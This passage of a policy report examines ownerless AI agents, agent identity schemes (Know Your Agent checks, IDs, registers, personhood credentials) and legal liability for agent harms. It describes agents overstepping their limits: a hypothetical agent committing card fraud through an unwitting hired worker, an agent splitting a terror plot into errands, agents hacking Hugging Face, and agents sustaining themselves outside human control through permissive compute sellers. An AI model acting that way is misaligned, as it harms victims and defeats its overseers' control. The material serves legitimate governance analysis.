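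Somebody also has to notice which attempts failed. A company can have an employee check an agent's work, though this may cost more than the computing. An agent without an owner would have to pay a reviewer out of its own earnings or risk sending bad work to clients. It would probably do best with short jobs that another program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

Competition would make even those jobs less profitable. Software is cheap to copy, so Shahidi and colleagues describe the supply of agents as virtually unconstrained and expect them to command lower prices than human agents. Suppose an ownerless agent earns $1.20 for every $1 it spends on computing. An ordinary company could run an equally good agent and also offer refunds, support and someone to sue. Clients would have little reason to choose the ownerless agent unless it was cheaper, and it couldn't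 charge less than its computing costs for long. It wouldn't have to pay profits to an owner, or perhaps taxes, so it might survive in a few niches. This argument is conjecture, since every agent in the published business trials had a sponsor.

An agent acting without a visible human also needs computing power. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an analysis in 2024 of how agents might sustain themselves outside human control. An agent that uses a commercial model through the developer's service is fairly easy to stop, because the developer can close the account. An agent that runs its own copy of a model depends on whoever rents it the machines.

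AI safety researchers disagree about whether legitimate sellers of computing power could cut off an agent with no visible human behind it. Those who think this is possible note that advanced models need expensive hardware and that large customers are easy to notice. Sellers can ask these customers to identify themselves, and governments can require sellers to ask. The more work the agents do, the more traces they leave for investigators.

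Others reply that suitable hardware is spread across many countries and that some sellers ask their customers few questions. If one government tightened its rules, the business could move to a country that wanted it, so shutting out every such agent might take an unusual degree of international cooperation. But they generally accept that ownerless agents would get only a small share of the world's computing power, far less than a large AI company has. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a few small operations could survive.

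Cutting these agents off from computing could work even if some sellers still served them. The agent that earns $1.20 for every $1 of computing loses money if its computing costs rise by more than 20%. If the large sellers refused to serve it, it might have to pay that much extra to a less careful seller, or to a person willing to rent machines in their own name, who would then be its sponsor. An agent that stole money or computing could keep running even if its business lost money.

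### Tax, wages and the proceeds

Income tax requires a taxpayer. If Sam's agent earns $10,000, the money is Sam's income and he declares it. If an agent works under a stolen identity, the employer may report the pay as the income of the identity theft victim, who never received it. If an agent had no owner, nobody would file a return. A government would still collect some tax, because the company that rented computing to the agent would pay tax on its profits, and a marketplace could add sales tax to what the agent sold. But if the agent earned $10,000 and spent $9,000 on computing, the remaining $1,000 would go untaxed. These claims about ownerless agents are conjectures, since no tax authority seems to have faced such a case.

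Wages depend more on whether software can do the work than on whether anybody can see it. The changes observed so far are small, such as a slight fall in demand on Upwork for the work most exposed to language models. Korinek expects a much larger shift if AI suddenly accelerates growth. Intellectual work would then lose value compared with physical work, until robots could do physical work as well. In his slides, he presents this as a symptom to watch for but doesn't estimate its size.

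Concealing the use of agents could keep some prices high for a while. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 when a person did it. If a freelancer had an agent finish such a job for $30, he could keep $170 as long as the client thought he had spent a day and a half on it. Once clients knew, somebody would offer the same work for $40. Until then, the extra income would go to the people who own the freelance accounts, not to workers in general.

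With delegated agents, customers may eventually get most of the gains. McKinsey expects competition to make banks pass most of their own savings from AI on to customers over time, and customers would benefit directly from higher interest on deposits. Platforms could keep more of the gains if customers had to use the platforms' own agents. Few companies make the models that every agent needs, so those companies could also take a larger share.

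Nobody could easily claim an ownerless agent's earnings. The agent would have no personal expenses, so it would spend its money on computing and occasionally on hiring people, and most of its income would go to the companies that own the machines. Anything it saved would stay in its wallet unless a court gave the money to a new owner, who would also need the private key to spend it.

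## Checking who stands behind an agent

A tax office collecting tax on an agent's earnings, or a client seeking a refund, has to find the person or company the agent acts for. A bank's identity check ties a name to an account, but it doesn't show whether the customer or a program later uses the account. Researchers have proposed four designs that would help. A Know Your Agent (KYA) check gathers evidence about an agent and the people behind it. An agent identifier works like a serial number for a running program. A public register would link agents to people or companies that answer for them. A personhood credential lets people prove online that they are human without giving their names.

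| Design | What the other side receives | Who verifies it | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know Your Agent check | Records of the agent's operator, abilities, permissions and actions | The business that runs the agent or deals with it | The principal's legal name and what the agent may do |
| Agent identifier | A signed serial number with information attached | Any service that the agent contacts | Which running program it is and perhaps its history, but usually not its user |
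| Public register | A registration number and a signature | The other side, with the register's help | That a known person or company answers for the agent |
| Personhood credential | A mathematical proof from a person's phone | The website | That a human is behind the account, but not which human |

A business could combine them, for example by accepting any registered agent for small orders and running a full KYA check before large ones.

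### One Know Your Agent check

Gong divides KYA into five dimensions and describes a purchase that can illustrate them. A financial firm's risk agent detects that some collateral has become volatile and buys a live price feed from another company's data agent. Suppose the feed costs $2 and the firm lets its agent spend up to $5 at a time (both figures are invented). A KYA check on this purchase would cover each of the five dimensions.

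1. Identity. The agent has a lasting identifier, which leads to a record of its operator and of the legal person behind it, in this case the firm.
2. Capability. The record lists the model version, the tools that the agent can use and the tests it has passed.
3. Authority. The firm's instructions allow the agent to buy market data from approved suppliers for up to $5. The seller is on the list and $2 is under the limit, so the purchase may go ahead. The agent might be able to sign a payment of $500, but that doesn't mean it may.
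4. Provenance. The firm keeps the quote, the payment and the seller's signed delivery receipt together. An auditor can follow the purchase from the price swing that prompted it to the risk report that used the data.
5. Recourse. A named employee can pause the agent or withdraw its permission to pay, and the firm knows where to complain if the feed turns out to be empty.

Nobody would do all these checks by hand for a $2 purchase. Gong wants routine purchases from approved suppliers to go through automatically, and wants people to step in when the supplier is new, the amount is unusual or somebody has changed the agent's permissions.

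The seller needs to know much less than the firm does. If the seller learned that the agent could spend $5, it might stop offering the feed for $2. Gong's records can stay private as long as the firm can reconstruct them and auditors can see them. The seller could then receive only confirmation that a real company stands behind the agent and has authorised this payment.

One check at the start isn't enough, because the operator may later switch the agent to a new model. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose tying the identifier to a digital fingerprint of the model and checking the agent's behaviour against that fingerprint over time. But *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technical standards, rules out behaviour as a sign of identity, because an agent can act differently each time it gets the same instruction. Behaviour might still show that something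 has changed, even if it can't establish which agent is acting.

For now, one company may not accept a Know Your Agent (KYA) check done by another. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), companies that sell agent platforms and security products increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in a different format. Gong finds no common standard for the evidence either.

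### A serial number for a running program

A chatbot may have millions of users, so knowing that "GPT-4" sent a message doesn't help much with a complaint. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) therefore propose identifying each instance, which is roughly one user's session with one system. Each ID would contain a unique string and attributes such as the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and links to any agents that created the instance or that it created. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

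Chan and colleagues use the example of a phone scam to show why links between agents' IDs matter. A user tells an agent to run the scam, and the agent creates sub-agents to make the calls, perhaps through several AI companies. Each sub-agent gives its ID to the phone company. When victims complain, the police find the IDs in the call records, follow the links back to the first agent, and ask the company that ran it who the user was. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could trace internet addresses instead, so in this case IDs might only save time.

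An ID is useful only if it belongs to the agent that presents it. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the phone company, make one up in an AI company's name, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures expose an invented ID. Copying is harder to prevent because the copied ID is genuine. To prevent it, somebody has to tie each ID to the messages its agent sends. If a phone company trusted IDs without that protection, the police might investigate an innocent user.

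IDs also create a privacy problem, even if they don't contain a name. Chan and colleagues propose showing the user's identity only to those who need it, such as the authorities. But websites could still compare their visitors' IDs to track an agent across the internet, much as advertisers track people with cookies. An agent that runs for months would reveal a lot about its user's tastes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users.

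Somebody who runs a model on their own computer has no AI company to issue the agent an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service like Let's Encrypt, which automated security certificates for websites, could issue one. For now, they recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people. They also want services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with lower limits. Keeping access open is fairer to people who run their own agents, but it also lets a scammer skip the ID and accept the lower limits.

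### A public register and two routes to accountability

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to set up registers of agents. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that lawmakers have concentrated on what the rules for AI should be and neglected the systems that would make rules workable. An essay she co-wrote for AI Frontiers describes how a register could work. The agent's principal would register it with an independent registry, which would issue an identifier that doesn't reveal the principal's name. The essay compares this to a licence plate, which other drivers can note down but can trace to the owner only through the registry. Each company that deals with the agent would see a different identifier, so two shops couldn't easily match their records on the same customer.

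Anyone dealing with an agent needs a quick way to confirm that it is registered. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a register for A-corps (companies that humans own and AIs run), starts from how a bank checks an ordinary LLC. The bank looks the company up in the state's register, finds out who manages it and asks them to confirm that they approve the deal. An agent could instead present a credential signed with its private key. The bank's computer would check the signature through a chain of certificates with the state at the top, much as a browser checks a website. This should take between a tenth and a third of a second, but it confirms only that the agent holds the right key, so a thief with a copy of the key would also pass.

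A register also needs a rule about who is accountable for each agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe two possible approaches in *An Economy of AI Agents*.

The first option is to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. States have long used registration this way. In ancient Athens, only a properly registered citizen could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract, and companies today have to register before they can sue. But the law seldom holds people responsible for things they could not foresee or prevent. Someone who tells an agent to make $1 million may have no idea how it will try, so Hadfield and Koh expect this option to need new liability rules.

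The second route treats the agent more like a corporation. The agent could sue and be sued in its own name, and it would have to own assets that a court could seize. Suppose a registered agent has $500 and causes $5,000 of damage. The victim gets at most $500 unless the law also requires insurance or a larger deposit. The rules would also have to stop the agent, or whoever controls it, from moving the money before the judgment.

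An ownerless agent could never comply with the first route, because it has nobody to register. Under the second, it could trade lawfully under its own name, but only after the law had changed. That would not meet the strong claim, which requires the agent to use today's systems as they stand.

A register could also keep a history of what each agent has done. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever, and they warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. If registration is cheap and unlimited, a cheat can start again under a new number.

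### Proof of a person without a name

A personhood credential limits fresh starts because each issuer gives a person only one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) bases the idea on AI's inability to pass as a person in the physical world or to break modern cryptography.

1. Sam shows an issuer, such as a government office, his passport. The issuer checks that he hasn't already received a credential and puts one on his phone.
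2. He signs up to a review site, which asks for proof that he is a person.
3. His phone combines a secret number in the credential with the site's name to compute a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The site stores the pseudonym. If Sam tries to open a second account with the same credential, his phone produces the same pseudonym and the site refuses. On any other site, his pseudonym would be different.

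The site doesn't learn Sam's name, and the issuer doesn't learn that he used the site. They shouldn't be able to work out either fact even by comparing records.

Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single issuer can shut a person out of the internet. Each person would then have a small number of credentials instead of one. If the review site accepted three issuers and allowed one account per credential, a shop owner who wanted 60 fake reviews would need the credentials of at least 20 people. At present, the owner may need only 60 email addresses. Adler and colleagues report that in 2017 bots sent nearly 18 million comments to an American consultation on internet rules.

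Sam could also use his credential to vouch for an agent. A marketplace would then know that a person stands behind the agent. If the agent cheated and Sam did nothing about it, the marketplace could suspend his credential, so he couldn't return with another agent. But Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim can't sue somebody they can't identify, and a tax office would have the same problem. Personhood credentials are therefore much better suited to reviews and votes than to loans or leases.

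Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Issuers that relied on passports would exclude them, and a hostile government could withhold credentials from its critics. Issuers could use other evidence, such as biometrics or vouching by people who already have credentials, but each method has errors and privacy risks. Adler and colleagues think exclusion is less likely if sites use credentials for extra features and keep the basic service open.

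People could also sell or lend their credentials to software. If a site doesn't limit the use of credentials, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and hand their accounts to AI. Bots already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs. A limit on accounts makes each credential scarcer, and regular renewal would eventually stop a sold credential from working. But the privacy protection weakens the penalty for lending. Because Sam's pseudonyms can't be connected, a suspension on one site doesn't affect his accounts on others, so he risks very little by renting out his credential for a site he never visits.

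Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, a related system. The paper discloses this connection and says it doesn't endorse any particular system.

### What a false identity has to cost

All four designs can make a false identity more expensive, and a simple formula shows when this is enough to stop a cheat. Suppose an account costs k to open and earns the cheat v in each period. In every period there is a probability p that the platform catches the cheat and closes the account, after it has earned that period's money. On average the account lasts 1/p periods, so:

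expected profit = v/p − k

In an invented example, a cheat's account earns $10 a week and has a 25% chance of getting caught each week. On average, it lasts four weeks and earns $40. If the account costs $50 to open, the cheat loses $10. If it costs $20, the cheat gains $20 and has a reason to open many more.

The platform could also improve its detection. If it had a 50% chance of catching the account each week, the average account would earn $20, so the cheat who paid $20 for an account would only break even.

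AI can make cheating profitable even if the checks stay the same. Suppose the $10 a week depends on writing that a person does for $8. The cheat keeps $2 a week, or $8 over the account's four-week life, and so loses $12 on a $20 account. If an agent does the writing for almost nothing, the same account makes a profit of about $20. Adler and colleagues believe that the need for human labour has so far limited the scale and quality of online deception. If they are right, accounts will have to become more expensive to deter cheats who no longer pay wages.

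Many agent identities cost almost nothing. Ramil and colleagues assume in their security analysis that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. Gong cites research that found many entries in one blockchain register of agents were placeholders with no active agent. If k, the cost of a new identity, is close to zero, the cheat profits however often the platform closes the accounts. A register number therefore deters fraud only if it costs a meaningful amount or the register limits how many each person can have.

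The price also has to be high compared with what the account can earn. In the Massachusetts case of North Korean remote workers, the American helpers received nearly $700,000 for a scheme that used more than 80 stolen identities, or less than $9,000 per identity. Each identity brought in about $60,000 on average. That price would make fake shoe reviews unprofitable, but it didn't stop people who could earn a programmer's salary.

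Honest users pay the price too. Someone who plans to sell on a site for ten years may not mind paying $50, but someone who wants to sell one old bicycle for $30 will go elsewhere. A refundable deposit is better for honest users because they get it back. If the $20 account in the example also required a $25 deposit, which the platform kept when it caught a cheat, the expected gain of $20 would become a loss of $5. Some people might still be unable to afford the deposit, and platforms would need a fair way to hear appeals, since they would gain $25 from each wrongful suspension.

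### What is law, and what is still a proposal

Most of these checks don't exist yet in a form that a business could demand from any agent.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| EU identity wallet | Law, with a deadline for member states at the end of 2026 |
| Verifiable Credentials, a format for signed digital claims | Published web standard, voluntary |
| British Columbia's Person Credential | Issued by a regional government |
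| US work on agent identity | Early work on standards |
| US identity checks by cloud providers | Proposed rule from January 2024 |
| KYA checks, agent identifiers and a public register of agents | Proposals, though companies already use their own versions of some checks |

The EU wallet is an app that holds official digital documents. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer one, and banks and large online platforms will have to accept it in many cases. Using it is voluntary. People can show a single fact, such as their age, and can use a pseudonym where no law requires their name. The wallet could therefore be a basis for personhood credentials, and Adler and colleagues mention it among projects with similar aims. But it identifies people and companies, not agents, so a website might not detect it if Sam logged in with his wallet and then let an agent take over.

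The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on identity and authorisation for AI agents at its cybersecurity centre, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Agent identity is also on the agenda of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative. Private companies normally don't have to follow NIST's guidance unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

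Existing technical standards mostly serve companies that want to control their own agents. *AI Identity* explains that these standards usually treat an agent as a workload, meaning a job on a company's computers, rather than as a user. The company's systems issue the job a certificate that the company's other programs accept, but this certificate is of little use to a shop that has never heard of the company. Some newer proposals add the name of the human or organisation that owns the agent and a record of how that owner delegated the task.

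Checks by cloud providers would matter most to an agent that runs on rented machines. A provider typically asks a new customer for an email address, a phone number and a payment card, which shows who is paying but not what will run on the machines. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the beneficial owners of corporate customers, and to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful AI models. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department had still not issued a final rule that year.

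Even as proposed, the rule left a large gap in checking who stands behind an agent, because it was aimed at foreigners. An American who rented machines in their own name and let an agent use them would not have faced the check.

### Agents that never enrol

A fraudster has little reason to register an agent, since an unregistered one can use a website as a person would without revealing that it has no ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that a service dealing only with agents can demand an ID from each one. This is harder for a shop with human customers, because it first has to work out which visitors are software. It also can't ask every program for an ID, since ordinary software doesn't have one.

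Lawmakers could encourage registration by offering legal advantages. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register with three tiers. The basic tier only gives an agent an identifier, while the higher tiers bring legal advantages. The main one is limited liability, which means the people behind an agent would normally risk only the money they had put into it. If they abused this protection, a court could remove it and make them pay in full. Limited liability could attract ordinary businesses, which worry about lawsuits, but it would be much less of an incentive for a thief who already expects to avoid paying.

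Businesses may also start to distrust agents that have no credentials. Adler and colleagues draw on an economic argument about voluntary disclosure. If trustworthy principals can easily prove that they exist, most will do so, and agents without credentials will look suspicious. But a missing credential is weak evidence of bad intentions as long as people who run their own agents can't get an ID, or millions of people have no papers to show an issuer.

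Services could require ID mainly for the few actions that do the most damage. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring it for large payments, phone calls and platforms where agents can hire people. An agent could still read websites and compare prices anonymously, but it would need an ID to move $10,000 or call a thousand pensioners.

A determined fraudster would then look for somebody to enrol on the agent's behalf. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines this problem in a design for a national system of agent identity in China. The Ministry of Public Security's identity service checks each person once, and organisations go through a separate government database. After that, the person can link new agents to their identity without another check, though they have to register each one deliberately. This is convenient for somebody with 20 honest agents, but it also helps a straw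 principal, a person who lends their name to agents they don't control, because one check can cover all of them. The paper acknowledges that repeating the check for each new agent would give better protection.

A registry could limit the number of agents per person, or question a student with no business who registers 500. It can't easily discover that a student has registered one agent and sold the login. If that agent then cheats somebody, the registry will lead the victim to the student, who may have no money and no idea what the agent was doing.

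## Who is liable, and what must be disclosed

Suppose Sam gives an agent $500 and access to his RentAHuman account, tells it to make as much money as it can, and goes on holiday. The agent finds a list of stolen card numbers online and uses one to order a $1,500 laptop, which the shop sends to a parcel locker. It pays a worker, Ana, $30 to collect the parcel and post it to a buyer, who pays $1,100 into Sam's account. The shop will probably have to refund the card's owner, and Ana has helped with a fraud that no human decided to commit.

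The shop could blame Sam, Ana, the agent's developer or RentAHuman. In criminal law, each one's liability depends mainly on what they knew and intended. If the shop sues for its $1,500, liability depends more on how careful they were. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) works through similar cases under English law.

Sam is probably not guilty of fraud, because he neither intended it nor knew about it. If he had told the agent to use stolen cards, he would be guilty even though he never used one himself. He could also commit a money-laundering offence by keeping the $1,100 once he suspected where it came from. To win a negligence claim, the shop would have to show that Sam owed it a duty of care, that he was careless, and that the harm was foreseeable. This would be easier to show if he had ignored an earlier complaint about the agent.

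Ana is guilty only if she knew the essential facts, a rule that Krook takes from a 1950 English case. She doesn't have to know that those facts amount to a crime. Deliberately not asking may also count as knowledge. One parcel for $30 gives her little reason to be suspicious, but a fifth parcel addressed to a fifth name would give her reason to be.

The developer did not intend the fraud either. It might be negligent if it had released the agent without safeguards after its tests showed the agent using stolen cards. But English criminal law is reluctant to punish a failure to act. If Sam had used a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, the developer could also argue that he was the real cause of the harm.

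The same rule about knowledge should apply to the platform, which Krook does not assess. RentAHuman could be an accessory if its staff knew what the parcel was for and let the job go ahead, but they are unlikely to have known unless somebody had reported it. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post, though not from federal criminal charges. The protection is less certain for things the platform does itself, such as holding Ana's fee and paying it out. RentAHuman had not responded to questions about Krook's paper when Help Net Security published *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*.

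### The innocent agent

Ana is what English law calls an innocent agent, a person whom somebody else uses to commit a crime without telling them the facts that make it one. The "agent" in this doctrine is a human. The law treats the planner as the person who committed the crime. Krook's example is a man named Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder.

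The doctrine works well when the planner is human. Krook imagines an agent that divides a terrorist attack into five errands and hires a different person for each: buying fertiliser, buying a backpack, renting storage space, finding out where a big sporting event will take place, and buying tickets to it. Every errand is legal, and none of the five people knows the plan. If a user ordered the attack, the user is guilty. But if the agent came up with a crime on its own, as it did for Sam, the planner is software, which legally cannot have criminal intent or stand trial. Krook calls this a responsibility gap.

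To measure the gap, he considers five situations:

- an agent that breaks the law on its own initiative
- a user who wants a crime
- a user whom nobody can identify
- a group of users
- a chain of agents that hire other agents

In each one he asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker would be liable, which gives 20 answers. By his count, only one is a clear yes, for the user who wants a crime committed. Ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine are no.

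That count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine refer to the AI agent itself, which present law treats as a tool that cannot be liable. Krook's tables contain only three other plain noes. Two are for the user and the developer when the agent acts on its own, and one is for the user whom nobody can identify. He describes the developer's liability as unlikely or very unlikely in three situations, and seems to include one of these in his total of nine. He also counts only criminal liability, so Sam might still have to compensate the shop.

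The gap may be wider than Krook suggests on one point. He writes that a user who wants a small crime is liable if the agent commits a bigger one of the same kind that the user foresaw as possible. English courts dropped that rule in 2016, when the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of intent. A user who knew that an agent might commit the bigger crime is therefore not automatically guilty when it does.

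The unidentified user is the hardest of the five for an investigator. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer, behind a service that hides their internet address, may leave no account and no record of their instructions. The worker is then the only human the police can find, and Krook warns that the police would have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. The worker's messages may also be the only evidence of what happened. If the agent had written to Ana that its user wanted one thing but it had decided on another, that message would help clear the user.

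### Krook's reforms

Krook wants more of the people involved to be liable. Users and workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, meaning that no one would have to prove intent or carelessness. Deliberately jailbreaking a model could become a crime, though he acknowledges that this might be too harsh on people who do it for research.

For developers, Krook borrows an idea from Australian law, which can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A prosecutor would not have to find one employee who intended the harm. He also suggests strict liability when an agent causes serious harm to society as a whole, similar to a chemical manufacturer's liability for polluting a river.

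He also proposes a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, with the user as the agent's keeper. He worries that a user could escape liability by not knowing that the agent was dangerous. Under the 1971 Act, the keeper's knowledge matters for ordinary animals, such as dogs, but the keeper of a species that the law classes as dangerous, such as a tiger, is liable even without knowing anything about that particular animal. Parliament would have to decide which of these rules should apply to an agent with a bank card.

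Strict liability for workers is the least convincing of these ideas, because Ana can't see the rest of the plan and an agent can easily choose errands that look harmless. Under Krook's more reasonable version, workers would have to take care when a request is suspicious, for example if an agent asked to send a huge sum through their account.

Krook rejects making AI agents themselves liable, mainly because he sees no way to punish them. If a court banned one running copy of a model, the user could open a new chat. If it banned the whole model, it would also punish millions of copies that had done nothing wrong. Agents have no body to imprison and, in his view, no capacity for guilt. A fine might work if an agent belonged to a company with money, such as the A-corp that Arbel proposes, but the company's human owners would then bear the cost.

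### What existing law already covers

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at a Stanford legal technology centre, think existing law can deal with most of this. According to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), they argue that a court doesn't need to know whether software can intend anything. Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds, and hold employers liable for what their employees do at work. They could likewise attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people who built it, sold it or used it.

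Gervais and Nay suggest five things for a court to consider when it decides whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional:

- how far it went beyond its instructions
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to trust it
- how well anyone can explain its behaviour
- where and with whom somebody put it to use

Sam's agent went far beyond a harmless instruction, which would count towards treating the fraud as intentional but wouldn't show who should pay. The five factors are a proposal that no court has adopted as a test.

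Some existing rulings and laws also limit a defendant's ability to blame an AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. California went further with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create strict liability, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was more at fault.

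In California, Sam therefore couldn't simply blame his agent, but he could argue that nobody would have expected it to use stolen cards. That argument will weaken as similar incidents become better known. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to independent researchers, were also behind an attack on a software registry. Such cases make it harder to call hacking by an agent unforeseeable, though the same isn't necessarily true of credit card fraud.

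Companies also have to supervise the work they delegate to software. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, write that delegating work to AI does not reduce a company's legal duties. American financial regulators increasingly expect firms to guard against unauthorised actions by their agents. The lawyers recommend treating an agent somewhat like an employee, with written instructions, limits on what it can access, human approval for important steps, and suspension if it exceeds its authority. A company without such controls would struggle to argue in court that it had been careful.

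Gervais and Nay are largely right about civil claims when the victim knows whose agent caused the harm. The shop can probably get compensation from somebody without any new theory of machine minds. Their argument is weaker in criminal law, where a court would hesitate to send Sam to prison for a plan he knew nothing about. It also doesn't help a victim who can't find a human or company behind the agent.

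### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The main American proposal for criminal liability, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals only with hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026, the day after a Senate subcommittee hearing on the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents.

The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act generally requires that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission. A company whose agent breaks into a server to finish a task can argue that no human intended it. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under the Act, but they face a similar problem proving intent.

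MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main provisions.

1. An operator, meaning a person or company that runs an agent, would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
2. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.
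3. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

In the first provision, Hawley probably means "recklessly" to describe the human, though the wording seems to apply it to the agent. In a newspaper article before the announcement, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way." Under that reading, a court would ask whether the operator had ignored an obvious risk, for instance by giving an agent administrator rights and no supervision.

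Most arguments about developers' liability would be about safeguards. AI companies routinely test how well their models can hack, so they could rarely claim that they had no reason to know that their models could be used for hacking. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards, and courts would have to decide whether safeguards that are easy to remove count as reasonable.

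The bill would do little for the shop that lost a laptop, because the agent committed fraud by using a stolen card number but didn't break into the shop's computer. Ana and RentAHuman neither built nor ran the agent. If the agent had instead hacked the shop to change the price, Sam could be liable as its operator, because the operator provision doesn't seem limited to companies. The developer could be liable even if nobody found Sam, so the bill would help with hacking by an ownerless agent if investigators could tell which model it used.

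Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its article, and the bill's prospects are uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and many Republicans prefer voluntary commitments. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Senators were also considering a broader approach that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

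Two lawsuits against OpenAI may show how far current law goes. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued under California's hacking and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dickinson Wright does not report a ruling in either case.

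### Contracts that place responsibility on the customer

While senators try to make developers liable, some developers use contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider it doesn't name updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Banks such as Wells Fargo have similar terms for customers' own agents. The legal scholar Kim (2026) expects companies' terms of service to be the most common form of AI regulation in the near future.

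The law firm Lathrop GPM reviewed several agent platforms' contracts for *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* and found mostly standard disclaimers, with few terms on the particular risks of agents. The software company Splunk has more specific terms. According to the security company PromptArmor, they make customers mainly responsible for reviewing and approving what Splunk's AI does. If a customer skips the required human review and a third party makes a claim against Splunk, the customer apparently has to cover the cost.

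A contract of this kind binds only those who agreed to it. If a furniture company's agent damages a supplier's computer system and the repair costs $50,000, the supplier can sue the AI provider as well as the furniture company, because it never accepted the provider's terms. If a court orders the provider to pay $20,000, the provider can use the contract to demand that money from the furniture company, though the contract is worth little if that company goes bankrupt. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, says that such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that controlled the agent in practice.

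Courts and contracts are moving in opposite directions, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which had supplied an employer's hiring software. The applicant did not have to show that Workday was the employer, because the court accepted that a supplier could be liable as the employer's agent.

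Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that a provider could win customers' trust by voluntarily accepting a duty to act in their interest. Another company could also openly take on part of the liability for an AI agent in return for a fee, as some companies already do in the payments industry by acting as the "merchant of record", the official seller in a transaction.

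Congress could limit what contracts may exclude. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which is separate from Hawley and Murphy's bill, would give agents, and in effect their providers, duties that customers can't sign away. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these include following the user's instructions, avoiding foreseeable harm and keeping auditable records. The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) has a section on "unconscionable" limits to liability. It would also classify AI systems as products, so people could sue over a defective agent much as they would over a defective car.

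### Telling people that they are dealing with software

A client who knows that a freelancer is software can ask who is responsible for it before paying. The broadest disclosure rule, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Providers that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

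The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Omnibus, which postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028. The original proposal for the Omnibus also allowed more time for marking AI-generated pictures and text, but it did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, so that duty appears to apply already.

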